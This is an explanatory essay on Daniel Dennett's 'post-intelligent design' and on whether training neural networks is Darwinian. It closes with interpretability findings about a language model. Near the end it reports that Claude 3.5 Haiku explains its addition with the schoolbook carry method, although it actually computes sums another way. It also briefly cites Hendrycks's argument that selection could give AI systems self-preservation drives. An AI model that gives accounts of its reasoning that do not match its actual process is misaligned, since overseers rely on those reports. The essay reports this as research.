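# Dennett's "post-intelligent design": deep learning as competence without comprehension

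## Dennett's argument from Darwin and Turing to machine learning

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher at Tufts University who wrote mainly about consciousness, free will and evolution. "Post-intelligent design" was his name for a period he thought was just beginning, in which human designers delegate some of their work to processes that resemble natural selection and accept products they don't fully understand. He used "intelligent design" to mean the work of human engineers, artists and planners, not the creationist doctrine. One of his main examples of post-intelligent design was machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from data how to do a task that no programmer has spelled out. He set out the idea in the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), a book about how minds evolved.

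The chapter depends on an argument that runs through the whole book. A thing can do something well without understanding what it is doing or why it works, which Dennett called competence without comprehension. He argued that comprehension grew out of such competence, first through biological evolution and then through culture, until people could design with foresight. Those people now find it useful to hand some of the design work back to processes that don't understand what they are doing.

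### Two strange inversions

Darwin's theory broke with the idea, suggested by everyday experience, that a maker has to be cleverer than the thing made. As Dennett put that idea in a presidential address that The Information Philosopher reproduces, "No horseshoe has ever made a blacksmith." One of Darwin's critics complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's account, nobody needs to know how to make "a perfect and beautiful machine" for one to get made, and he called this a strange inversion of reasoning. Dennett adopted the phrase in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009). He thought the critic had understood Darwin perfectly and was wrong only to be outraged.

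Natural selection needs a population whose members differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and whose offspring inherit those differences. Over enough generations, this produces wings and eyes without anything in the process planning them.

Dennett liked to illustrate the point with photographs of an Australian termite mound and Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, which have strikingly similar outlines. In an Oxford talk, *If Brains Are Computers, What Kind of Computers Are They?* (2013), he emphasized how differently the two were made. Gaudí had blueprints, manifestos and a chain of command. The termites have a queen, but she doesn't direct them. Each termite responds to triggers in its immediate surroundings as its genes dispose it to, and together they build a structure that, according to a profile of Dennett in Tufts Now, regulates the colony's temperature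 and gases. The church is a product of top-down intelligent design, in which someone represents the goal and the reasons for each part before building begins. Bottom-up design, which produced the mound, accumulates through many small steps, none of which requires understanding of the whole.

Alan Turing's inversion concerned calculation. When he published his paper on computable numbers in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did long calculations, very often a woman with a degree in mathematics. As Dennett recounted in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), Turing took these clerks as his model and gradually removed the understanding from their work. He supposed that a clerk can take in only so many symbols at once, and that those symbols and the clerk's current "state of mind" determine what the clerk does next and which state follows. He split any step that still called for discernment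 into simpler ones. For example, a person may have trouble telling apart two long rows of nines that differ by a single digit, but the comparison can be broken into many small checks that need no skill. The result is a set of rules that a mechanism can follow. Turing also proved that a single such machine, with the right instructions, can do the work of any other. Dennett concluded that to be a perfect computing machine, "it is not requisite to know what arithmetic is."

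Little of this is controversial. The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected Dennett's account of consciousness when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, but he accepted that organisms do most of what keeps them alive without comprehending it. People digest meals and turn sound waves into sentences without knowing how they do it.

Dennett himself raised a problem with the comparison between Darwin and Turing, which is that computers have designers. Turing understood arithmetic very well, and if a calculating machine owes its competence to his comprehension, it seems to support the old view that cleverness comes from something cleverer. Dennett replied that Turing was himself a product of evolution, "one of the twigs on the Tree of Life", so the machine's competence ultimately traces back to processes that understood nothing. He also pointed to Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence,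 which described a computer that learns. Its basic rules never change, but they govern how other, temporary rules change with experience. Turing compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The designer of such a machine writes the procedure for learning, and the machine learns the rest.

### Comprehension as a matter of degree

*Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of the book, offers working definitions of competence and comprehension. Competence is the ability to achieve a goal, such as finding food or solving an equation. Comprehension is closer to the ordinary sense of understanding, a grasp of the principles that explain why a thing is as it is. Dennett's thesis was that comprehension consists of competences, layered and combined until together they count as comprehension, and that it therefore comes in degrees.

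Dennett used the word "sorta" for the intermediate cases. A computer's central processor does not know what addition is, but it reliably adds when a program instructs it to, so it sorta understands the command. Some levels up, the operating system sorta understands that it is checking for transmission errors. Higher still, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. At each level, an engineer can assume that the parts below work well enough and use them as slightly smarter building blocks for the next level. Dennett put people on the same scale. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and he himself only sorta understood E=mc².

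Lindeman (2018), in a review for *Philosophy in Review*, summarises the book's corresponding ladder for animals. Evolution fixes the behaviour of the simplest creatures, which Dennett called Darwinian. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn from reward and punishment. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions internally before risking them. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, have a culture full of thinking tools such as words, maps and arithmetic. Only humans belong to this last group, in which Dennett located comprehension in the full sense.

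Some philosophers reply that understanding is all or nothing. On their view, you either believe that snow is white or you don't. Dennett answered with an analogy to species. There was no first mammal born to non-mammal parents, yet mammals are real. The analogy shows that two things can be very different even if a gradual path connects them. It does not show that understanding develops along such a path, so it gives people who think otherwise little reason to change their minds.

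Dennett also needed a way to talk about purposes that nobody understands. A free-floating rationale is a reason for a feature's usefulness that no one, including the feature's bearer, has ever represented. Antelopes pursued by a lion sometimes leap high into the air, which seems a waste of effort. Biologists explain that only a fit animal can manage the display, so the lion is better off chasing a different one. This was the reason for the leaping long before any biologist stated it, and neither animal has ever needed to know it. *Dennett's Project*, a critical review from the Christian Research Institute, quotes Dennett's line "There were reasons long before there were reason-representers."

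Dennett separates the existence of a reason from its representation in a mind. Gaudí could reflect on his reasons and revise them, while the termites cannot. *Mental Evolution* concludes that this distinction clears Dennett of playing on the word "reason", even though a person's reasons involve foresight and an antelope's leg muscles do not. The review adds that this way of talking is more a recommendation than the conclusion of an argument. That seems right, since biologists could say all they need to about the antelope in terms of causes and effects. The advantage of Dennett's vocabulary is that it gives us a single way to describe the design of mounds, churches and computer programs.

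The intentional stance plays a similar role for minds. Taking it means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted it with two other strategies, and *The Singleton Fallacy*, a paper on language models, gives examples of all three. Physical properties are enough to predict what a piece of wood will do when something sharp hits it. For a chainsaw, it is quicker to consider what the parts are for and predict that pulling the cord will make the chain turn. For animals and people, we generally have to consider what they want and what they think is going on. We can use any of the three strategies on a chess program, but anyone who hopes to beat it will assume that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board.

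Dennett regarded this as more than pretence. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* quotes him calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though he held that it can be discerned only by someone who adopts the strategy and finds that it predicts well. The stance works on termite colonies as well as on people, so its success with a system shows that the system is competent, but not how much it comprehends.

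### The Darwinian space for culture

Most of what people make falls somewhere between the termite mound and the church. To show where these things fall, Dennett borrowed a diagram from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. He had praised Godfrey-Smith's book in a 2011 review symposium with Kim Sterelny and David Queller.

Godfrey-Smith's diagram is a cube in which a process's position shows how closely it resembles textbook natural selection. One axis measures how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another measures how smooth the "fitness landscape" is, meaning whether small changes in design make small differences to success, which allows step-by-step improvement. The third measures how far success depends on an individual's own properties rather than on luck or location. Textbook cases are at the corner (1,1,1), and processes that are not Darwinian at all are at (0,0,0).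 A lineage can also move within the cube. The cells of the human body descend from single-celled organisms whose survival depended on their own properties, but a developing nerve cell survives largely because it happens to be in the right place. Godfrey-Smith called this kind of shift de-Darwinization.

For culture Dennett turned the cube upside down and relabelled it. Darwinian processes now occupy the corner at (0,0,0), and intelligent design occupies the corner at (1,1,1). His axes are these:

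- **Comprehension:** how much anyone involved understands about what is being made and why it works.
- **Control:** whether order arises bottom-up, out of local interactions, or somebody imposes it top-down on the whole.
- **Search:** whether new variants turn up at random, or a designer looks only where there is reason to expect something good.

Fishing boats in Brittany illustrate the Darwinian end. The French philosopher Alain observed in 1908 that boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, so the sea selects the designs. Dennett remarked that any theories the builders have about hulls, right or wrong, may speed up the improvement a little, but that the boats would improve without them. For the opposite corner he used Picasso's boast, "I don't search, I find." That would be pure intelligent design, a leap straight to the best solution with no trial and error. In *The De-Darwinizing of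 Cultural Change* (2013), Dennett called the boast baloney and added that it is not true of anybody, which makes the top corner an ideal that real designers only approach.

On Dennett's account, human culture began near the bottom corner and has drifted upward. Nobody invented the first words. They spread from speaker to speaker like a virus, and those that were easy to remember and repeat outlasted the rest. Dennett called such items memes, Richard Dawkins's term for units of culture that get copied. Words let people do things their ancestors could not, such as ask themselves a question and then look for the answer. People came to notice and criticise their own habits, and eventually to make new ones on purpose. The use of the word "meme" has changed in a similar way. Dawkins coined it for cultural items that have no author, but people now hold competitions to design memes that will go viral.

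The drift toward intelligent design is never complete. Even Bach, Dennett's model of an intelligent designer, built his cantatas on Lutheran hymn tunes that generations of churchgoers had already selected. Most of culture sits in the middle of the cube, where people exploit one another's weaknesses with only a partial understanding of why their tricks work.

The diagram's flexibility is also its weakness. *Mental Evolution* objects that Dennett allows nearly every interesting parameter of natural selection to vary, which makes the theory's empirical content hard to pin down. If almost any process fits somewhere in the cube, placing a process there tells us little unless we specify where it lies and on which axes.

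### The age of post-intelligent design

In the final chapter Dennett argued that the drift toward intelligent design has begun to reverse because designers have taken to heart the biologist Leslie Orgel's second rule, that evolution is cleverer than you are. Biologists usually quote the rule to colleagues who cannot see how some feature could have evolved. Engineers can read it as advice to use a process that finds solutions no one would have thought of. In the abstract for a lecture at Indiana University, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett wrote that we now "harness the exploratory power of evolution to do the heavy lifting".

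Dennett presented the idea before the book appeared. In a talk on 19 March 2015 he told his audience that they seemed to be living in the age of intelligent design and were about to leave it for an age of post-intelligent design, and he cited Orgel's rule as the reason. His examples were genetic algorithms (programs that breed solutions by mutation and selection), evolutionary architecture, nanotechnology, laboratory-evolved proteins and deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) he attributed the recent breakthroughs in AI to a turn away from imitating human thought. He wrote that researchers had begun using computers to find patterns in huge bodies of data "without trying to make them understand what they are doing".

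The chapter opens with the limits of human understanding. Some thinkers, including Noam Chomsky, hold that certain questions are permanently beyond the human brain, as algebra is beyond a dog's. Dennett replied that people understand things collectively. Andrew Wiles got the credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but he relied on the work of many other mathematicians, and other experts had to check the proof. His reply matters for what comes next in the chapter because it sets a generous standard for what counts as "our" understanding. A system is beyond its makers in Dennett's sense only if the whole community of experts, with all its tools, cannot follow how the system works.

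Frances Arnold's proteins are the example that fits the theory best. Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wanted enzymes that would carry out reactions of her choosing. Chemists knew too little about how a protein's sequence determines its behaviour to design such enzymes from scratch, so she used directed evolution. In this method, the experimenter makes many mutated copies of the gene for an existing enzyme, has bacteria or other cells produce the corresponding proteins, tests which of them do the desired job best, and repeats the process with the best ones. Arnold understood what she was selecting for but did not have to know beforehand which mutations would help, or why. In terms of the cube, the goal comes from the top down while the variation stays close to random.

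The American composer David Cope wrote Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program that analyses a composer's scores, picks out characteristic patterns and recombines fragments into new pieces. It produced thousands of works in the styles of Bach, Brahms and others. At the Montreal Bach Festival in 2015, an audience of more than 300 heard genuine Bach alongside two pieces by EMI, and substantial minorities mistook EMI's pieces for Bach. One concert audience is weak evidence, but a program that persuades even a minority at a Bach festival has considerable competence, and nobody supposes that EMI understands the music it produces.

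IBM's Watson defeated the quiz champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It generated many candidate answers to each clue and scored them against evidence from an enormous store of text. Dennett observed that Watson could not hold an ordinary conversation and that it depended on the understanding of the people who had written the text. The first observation is now dated, because language models that can converse about almost anything arrived within a few years of the book.

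DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Go players often cannot explain why a position looks good to them and attribute their judgement to intuition. Dennett took AlphaGo to show that repeated trial and correction can produce this kind of judgement without a player's insight.

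Dennett extended the point from single programs to the whole field by drawing on *The Master Algorithm* (2015), in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos sorted machine learning into five "tribes". Symbolists infer general rules from examples by running deduction in reverse. Connectionists adjust the strengths of the connections in neural networks. Evolutionaries breed programs. Bayesians revise probabilities as evidence comes in, and analogizers judge a new case by its likeness to old ones. Dennett saw the same pattern in all five, a mindless bottom-up process that sifts huge numbers of possibilities for the few that work. But only the evolutionaries copy natural selection on purpose. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes how each parameter affects the error and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. Critics object that this is not a Darwinian process.

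Dennett thought that a sentence the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," was becoming obsolete. Taken literally, the sentence says that we must be able to create a thing to understand it, and no example in the chapter contradicts that. Arnold and DeepMind supply cases of creation without understanding, which undermine the converse. We can no longer assume that whoever can build a thing must know how it works, as we safely could with clocks and bridges.

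### The machine and its makers

When applied to AI, "competence without comprehension" can therefore mean that the machine does not understand what it is doing, or that the people who built it do not understand how it does it. Dennett asserted both, often together, but neither claim follows from the other.

A pocket calculator understands nothing, but its engineers can explain every step it takes. EMI is much the same, since Cope wrote its rules himself. The book's human example is the wartime uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where tens of thousands of workers became expert at minding dials and levers without knowing what the plants were for, though the planners knew. AlphaGo is different because its programmers, who wrote the training procedure and could read every number in the finished network, could not explain from those numbers why it preferred one move to another. Turing had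 expected this of learning machines, and wrote in 1950 that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

The makers' ignorance of how a system works is no evidence that the system comprehends nothing. Parents have children without knowing how to wire a brain, and the children come to understand a great deal. Researchers might also one day explain every connection in a trained network and still conclude that it understands nothing. Judging whether a system comprehends requires evidence of what it can do and how it does it, while judging whether its engineers understand it requires evidence of what they can explain and predict.

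Dennett's own gradualism also limits what it can mean to say that a machine lacks comprehension. If comprehension consists of competences and has no sharp lower boundary, then a program that lacks it has too few of the relevant competences, or the wrong ones, and more engineering could change that. In 2012 he wrote that robots had not yet arrived at "real" understanding but were getting closer. Five years later, according to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, he expected computers to keep gaining competence but doubted that genuine comprehension would follow soon, because they lacked the autonomy and social practices that had produced it in people.

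## Whether training a neural network is Darwinian design

Dennett grouped machine learning with processes that resemble natural selection. The resemblance is plain in evolutionary algorithms, but engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent. Whether gradient descent belongs in the group depends on what natural selection requires.

Godfrey-Smith, whose diagram Dennett borrowed, offers an answer in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). He keeps the three familiar conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and adds that the variation must help cause those differences. He does not require the variation to be random, and he thinks it makes no theoretical difference whether nature or a person does the selecting. If a disease kills the weaker members of a population and nobody reproduces, only part of the process has taken place. There is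 also no selection for height if tall individuals have more children just by chance.

### Gradient descent, step by step

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. An error function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent computes the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

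A network with a single parameter w and the error L(w) = (w − 3)² does best at w = 3, but the procedure uses only the slope at the current value. At w = 0 the error is 9 and the slope, 2(w − 3), is −6, so raising w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the error drops to 5.76. The slope is now −4.8, and the next step takes w to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3.

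With mutation, we start again from w = 0, test w = 0.5 and w = −0.5, and get errors of 6.25 and 12.25. A breeder would keep the first and discard the second. The two trials also give the slope, because the errors differ by −6 over a distance of 1, which is −6 again. (The match is exact for this curve. For most curves it is close only when the mutations are small.) Both methods use how slight changes in w affect the error. Mutation finds this by making variants and testing them, while gradient descent calculates it without making any.

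That difference matters for Godfrey-Smith's conditions. A single network in training is not a population. We could call each updated version the offspring of the one before, and it would resemble its parent, but every version has exactly one successor, so none reproduces faster than any other. The fact that the updates are computed rather than random is a weaker reason to deny that training is Darwinian, since Godfrey-Smith allows variation aimed at improvement. An engineer who computed a helpful change for each of a thousand networks, then copied the best ones, would be running an evolutionary process with unusually well-aimed mutations.

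Dennett might have replied that reproduction isn't essential. In the 2011 symposium on Godfrey-Smith's book, he complained that the book gave too little weight to persistence. A university's student body keeps some of its character even as students arrive and leave each year, and Dennett thought that chemical systems before the first living things could have built up useful features in a similar way. In the same symposium, Godfrey-Smith insisted on reproduction. Replying to Kim Sterelny's example of acacia trees and the ants that live in them and guard them, he said that such a partnership is not a unit of selection because it does not reproduce as a whole.

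Gradient descent fails even Dennett's looser test, because persistence can count as selection only if some things last and others don't. *Functions and Populations* (2024) argues that a trait can owe its function to differences in persistence, but only in a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. The connections inside a network could perhaps serve as that population. Fernando (2012) classes most theories that treat the brain in roughly this way, such as Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, as selectionist but not truly Darwinian, because nothing in them makes copies that carry hereditary variation. The same applies to artificial networks, whose connections get stronger or weaker but aren't copied.

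### Why mutation gets expensive

Two trials were enough to find the slope for one parameter, but testing a billion parameters separately would take two billion runs of the network for a single update. Engineers avoid this with backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find all billion slopes with only as much computation as a few runs take.

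Mutating all the parameters at once takes fewer trials, but most of each mutation is wasted, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the downhill direction. We can estimate the waste from a formula for very small mutations that Whitelam, Selin and colleagues derive in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). If we keep only the mutations that don't raise the error, the average improvement per trial is about 1/√(2πN) of that from a gradient step of the same length, where N is the number of parameters. That is about 1/217 for a network with 7,489 parameters, the size of one they tested, and about 1/79,000 for a network with a billion.

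Mutation still works when the error jumps abruptly and there is no slope to compute. Whitelam and colleagues cite work in which evolutionary methods competed well with gradient methods on hard reinforcement learning problems.

### Formal links between evolution and learning

Whitelam and colleagues' main result is that, under certain conditions, mutation and gradient descent follow the same path. Their mutation procedure changes every parameter of one network by a small random amount with standard deviation σ. It then accepts the change with probability min(1, e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the resulting change in error and a larger β makes harmful mutations less likely to be accepted. When the mutations are very small, the parameters drift downhill at a rate of βσ²/2 times the slope, plus random noise. Averaging over many runs removes the noise and leaves ordinary gradient descent. If the procedure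 accepts only mutations that don't increase the error, the parameters still drift downhill, but at a speed that doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

They checked this by training a network with eight hidden layers to reproduce a sine curve. Averaging 100 mutation runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. In a noisier test that also accepted some harmful mutations, single runs differed greatly from the gradient path, and only the average of 1,000 runs followed it.

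The proof assumes tiny mutations and an error that depends only on the parameters, whereas engineers usually estimate the error from a fresh random sample of data at each step. It also applies only to a single copy of a network, not to populations of networks that exchange information, and it does not cover mutations that change a network's wiring.

So the theorem supports Dennett's view less than it first seems to, because it equates gradient descent with a marginal case of natural selection, with one parent and one mutant at a time. The mathematics also comes from physics, where researchers in the 1990s proved a similar correspondence for a randomly jostled particle that a force pulls downhill. Nobody concludes from this that the particle evolves by natural selection. The theorem does support Dennett's more modest claim that a process can arrive at a good design without foresight, whether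 by trial or by calculation.

Other researchers have drawn the comparison in the opposite direction. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that results from learning theory can explain how evolution produces apparently intelligent designs. They begin with the networks in which genes regulate one another. Selection alters the connections in these networks in whatever direction increases fitness, much as training alters the connections in a neural network in whatever direction increases reward.

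*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes an old puzzle about how organisms could become better at evolving, given that natural selection cannot favour a feature for its usefulness in a future environment. A neural network trained on past examples can often handle new ones that share their structure. If selection shapes the connections between genes in an equivalent way, past environments could leave a lineage disposed to produce variants that are useful in new environments.

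The argument requires heritable variation in the connections themselves and future environments that resemble past ones in some respects. It also assumes a population under natural selection. It therefore gives us reason to think that Darwinian processes can learn, but not that everything that learns is Darwinian.

### Breeders and programmers

People choose a network's architecture, its training data and its objective, which makes training look more like selective breeding than like evolution in the wild. *The Selfish Machine* uses Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. It disputes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance.

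Dennett can accept all of this. He called the new period "post-intelligent" because intelligent designers set a mindless process to work. Frances Arnold, for example, chose what her enzymes should do. The comparison with breeding also makes training look more Darwinian than it is. Breeding meets Godfrey-Smith's conditions because a breeder keeps many animals and lets only some reproduce, but gradient descent on one network does not meet them. Breeding better describes what happens between training runs, when a laboratory trains several networks with different settings and builds the next from the best of them.

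Edward A. Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects, conversely, that Dennett was wrong to treat even ordinary software as top-down design. Dennett's example was a lift controller, whose engineers anticipate every situation it will meet. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Lee accepts the example but denies that it is typical. Nobody planned Wikipedia or a modern banking system as a whole. Programmers combine and alter existing modules, users adopt some of the results and abandon others, and the successful programs bring in money that pays for more programs like them. Dennett was willing to say that the sea designs Breton fishing boats, and Lee sees no reason to treat software differently, suggesting that teenagers rather than engineers may have designed Snapchat.

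Lee concedes that programmers have purposes, but compares their work to animal husbandry and insists that "facilitated evolution is still evolution". In a longer version on the website of his book Plato and the Nerd, he writes that a deep learning program's structure "is designed, but its behavior evolves".

Lee's account of software fits Godfrey-Smith's conditions better than gradient descent does, because there are many programs and some are copied more than others. Its weak point is heredity, since it is hard to say which earlier program is the parent when a programmer assembles an application from forty modules and rewrites half of them. Even so, Lee makes Dennett's "age of intelligent design" look less intelligent than the name implies. Dennett could accept this, because he already placed most of culture in the middle of his cube. He could add that somebody wrote each line of Wikipedia's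 software, which is not true of a trained network's parameters.

### The five tribes

Pedro Domingos divided machine learning into five "tribes", and Dennett extended the Darwinian pattern to all of them. In *Prologue to The Master Algorithm*, Domingos gives each tribe its own main algorithm, and these algorithms differ greatly in how Darwinian they are.

The evolutionaries' genetic programming meets every condition for Darwinian design, because programs vary, the better ones get copied, and the copies inherit their features. The symbolists' inverse deduction partly meets them. It proposes general rules that would explain the data and discards those that fail, and some versions build new candidates by modifying the survivors.

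Bayesian updating follows the same arithmetic as selection, as Fernando notes. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable and the evidence is four times as likely if the first is true. Bayes's rule then gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Two strains of bacteria that start in equal numbers will end up with the same shares if the first leaves four times as many descendants. But hypotheses don't have offspring, and Bayes's rule doesn't generate new hypotheses.

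The connectionists' backpropagation lacks a population. The analogizers' support vector machine is even less Darwinian. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In the standard version, finding that boundary is a mathematical problem with a single best answer, which a computer calculates.

Dennett was right that none of the five algorithms needs to understand what it is learning, but wrong if he meant that they all work by selection. The computer scientist Ernest Davis found a similar fault in Domingos's conjecture that one algorithm could learn everything. In *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015), a review of Domingos's book, Davis objected that the arguments for the conjecture use words such as "learning" and "algorithm" in different senses and so support different claims. The phrase "sifting possibilities"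 has the same problem when it is used for both breeding computer programs and solving for a boundary.

### Three cases in the Darwinian space

The axes of Dennett's cube are comprehension, control and search. None of them represents reproduction, so a process can be near the cube's Darwinian corner without meeting Godfrey-Smith's conditions. The table therefore also covers whether each process involves reproduction.

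| Process | Comprehension | Control | Search | Do variants reproduce at different rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed protein evolution | Chemists know the goal but not which mutations will help | People set the goal and pick the winners | Close to random | Yes |
| AlphaGo's self-play | Programmers know the rules of Go but not why particular moves are good | People set the goal, and the games supply the feedback | Partly random moves, then calculated updates | No |
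| A language model learning to predict text | Engineers know the objective but not what the model will learn in meeting it | People choose the text and the objective | Calculated updates | No |

Directed evolution is the most Darwinian of the three, even though a person decides which variants survive. In *Evolution is at work in computers as well as life sciences*, Hintze (2018) took Arnold's Nobel Prize as a reminder of how closely biology and computation are connected.

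AlphaGo is an intermediate case. In self-play it tried moves, and those that led to wins became more probable, which is trial and error in a fairly ordinary sense. It played against earlier versions of itself, but those versions served as opponents and left no competing lines of descent.

A language model doesn't learn to predict text by trial and error. The training text contains the word that came next, and the slope of the model's error is used to adjust its parameters so that word becomes more probable. Later training often does involve trial and error, with the model producing several answers and a grader scoring them. The most Darwinian part of a language model's history may come after its release, if developers can download its parameters, modify them and pass on their own versions. These versions vary, inherit parameters from earlier ones and spread at different rates.

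Gradient descent also reveals a gap in Dennett's search axis, which runs from random variation to a designer who looks only where there is reason to expect something good. The slope is such a reason, and gradient descent follows it at every step, so the search is directed even though no designer has to consider the slope.

### What survives

If training is bottom-up but not Darwinian, Dennett keeps the part of his argument he needed most. Gradient descent is clearly bottom-up design, since no step depends on understanding the whole. It can still produce networks with abilities their engineers didn't specify and couldn't have written by hand.

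Dennett loses some of the support he drew from biology. Orgel's rule that evolution is cleverer than you are sums up experience with living things, so trust in gradient descent has to rest on gradient descent's own results. It also becomes harder to justify saying that parts of a network have functions. According to *Functions and Populations*, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping once gave some animals an advantage over others. A part of a network that detects edges in pictures has no such history. Dennett's free-floating rationales require less and carry over more easily, since the part has its present form because that form reduced the error.

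Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favors selfish drives in AI systems does not apply to a single training run, because a network in training does not compete with other networks to reproduce. If selection does give AI systems such drives, it will have to act on whole models, as people choose which ones to copy, modify and keep running.

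## Whether the systems understand, and whether people can understand them

AlphaGo's programmers could read every number in their network but couldn't explain its moves. A system is opaque when people can inspect all its parts but don't understand how it produces its outputs. Dennett expected people to rely on more and more opaque systems, and he doubted that the systems understood anything. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how trained networks work, and some of their findings bear on what the networks understand.

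### Why reading the parameters isn't enough

Suppose a network has a parameter of 0.37 on the connection between two of its units. An engineer can learn from that number how strongly the first unit affects the second, but not what makes the first unit active or what the second contributes to the output, because those depend on thousands of other connections. With enough time, the engineer could do all the multiplications for one input by hand and get the right output, but would have to do them all again to find out what the network does with a different input.

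In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with the remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth, as a gardener does with water and a trellis, but they don't decide the exact structure.

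Growth is a better comparison than natural selection, since neither a plant nor a network in training is a population. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, so Amodei goes too far when he calls our ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Unlike the brewers, though, AI developers have a complete record of what is going on inside their networks.

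Dennett took Orgel's second rule, that evolution is cleverer than you are, as a reason to get better at reverse engineering such designs, not to give up on explaining them. Reverse engineering is working out how a finished thing works and what its parts are for. Human engineers usually give each part one job and shield it from the others, because unforeseen side effects can ruin a design. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps any side effect that happens to help, so one part may end up with several jobs. A biologist who can see no point in some feature should therefore doubt the hypothesis before concluding that the design is bad. The same applies to neural networks, since gradient descent also keeps whatever reduces the error, however untidy it is.

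### Two black boxes

Reverse engineers can also fail by looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Dennett illustrated this with a fable, *Two Black Boxes* (1992), which he included in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995).

A copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, scientists find that pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green light flash. The amber light never flashes. They tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 ones and zeros. Box B contains an ordinary computer. The scientists can follow any string through its billions of operations and see exactly why a particular light flashes, yet they can't work out what the strings that turn on the red light have in common. If they change even one digit of a string, the amber light usually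 flashes, and it also flashes for almost every string they make up at random. Box A contains another computer, which consults a clock to vary its strings. About once in a billion presses, it sends a string that makes the wrong light flash.

Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, then explain how they work. Each spent years filling a database with truths about the world. Pressing *a* makes Al's computer pick something it "believes" and send it as an English sentence, while pressing *b* makes it send something it takes to be false. Bo's computer checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false, and amber for anything that isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can trigger the red light by typing "Houses are bigger than peanuts", or the green light by typing "New York is the capital of Spain".

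The scientists had traced every cause and still missed the pattern, because they could have seen it only by considering what the strings meant. Dennett conceded that some description in ones and zeros must pick out the red strings, but he thought it would be too inscrutable for anyone to use to explain them or write new ones. He made the same point about speech, where the sounds that English speakers hear as "r" share no simple physical property.

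An engineer with a full record of a trained network's arithmetic is in the scientists' position, but has no equivalent of Al and Bo, who knew the answer because they had designed the boxes. Researchers have to find the meaningful description themselves, and a short one may not exist.

### Reading a language model

Interpretability research tries to find such descriptions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features affected later ones and drew a diagram of the most important connections.

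They then tested their diagrams on the original model. When it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", for example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The model adds 36 and 59 by following two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The same table entry is active in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

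They also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but having learned to do sums in a different way. Its explanations therefore need not match its methods.

Dennett told Will Knight, in the MIT Technology Review article *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017), that people should understand as well as possible how these systems reach their answers, and should not trust a system that can't explain itself better than people can. A plausible story doesn't meet that standard, because people readily supply one even when they are wrong about how they did something. Claude's account of its addition doesn't meet it either, but the sum was correct, and the researchers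 discovered the model's method without relying on its account.

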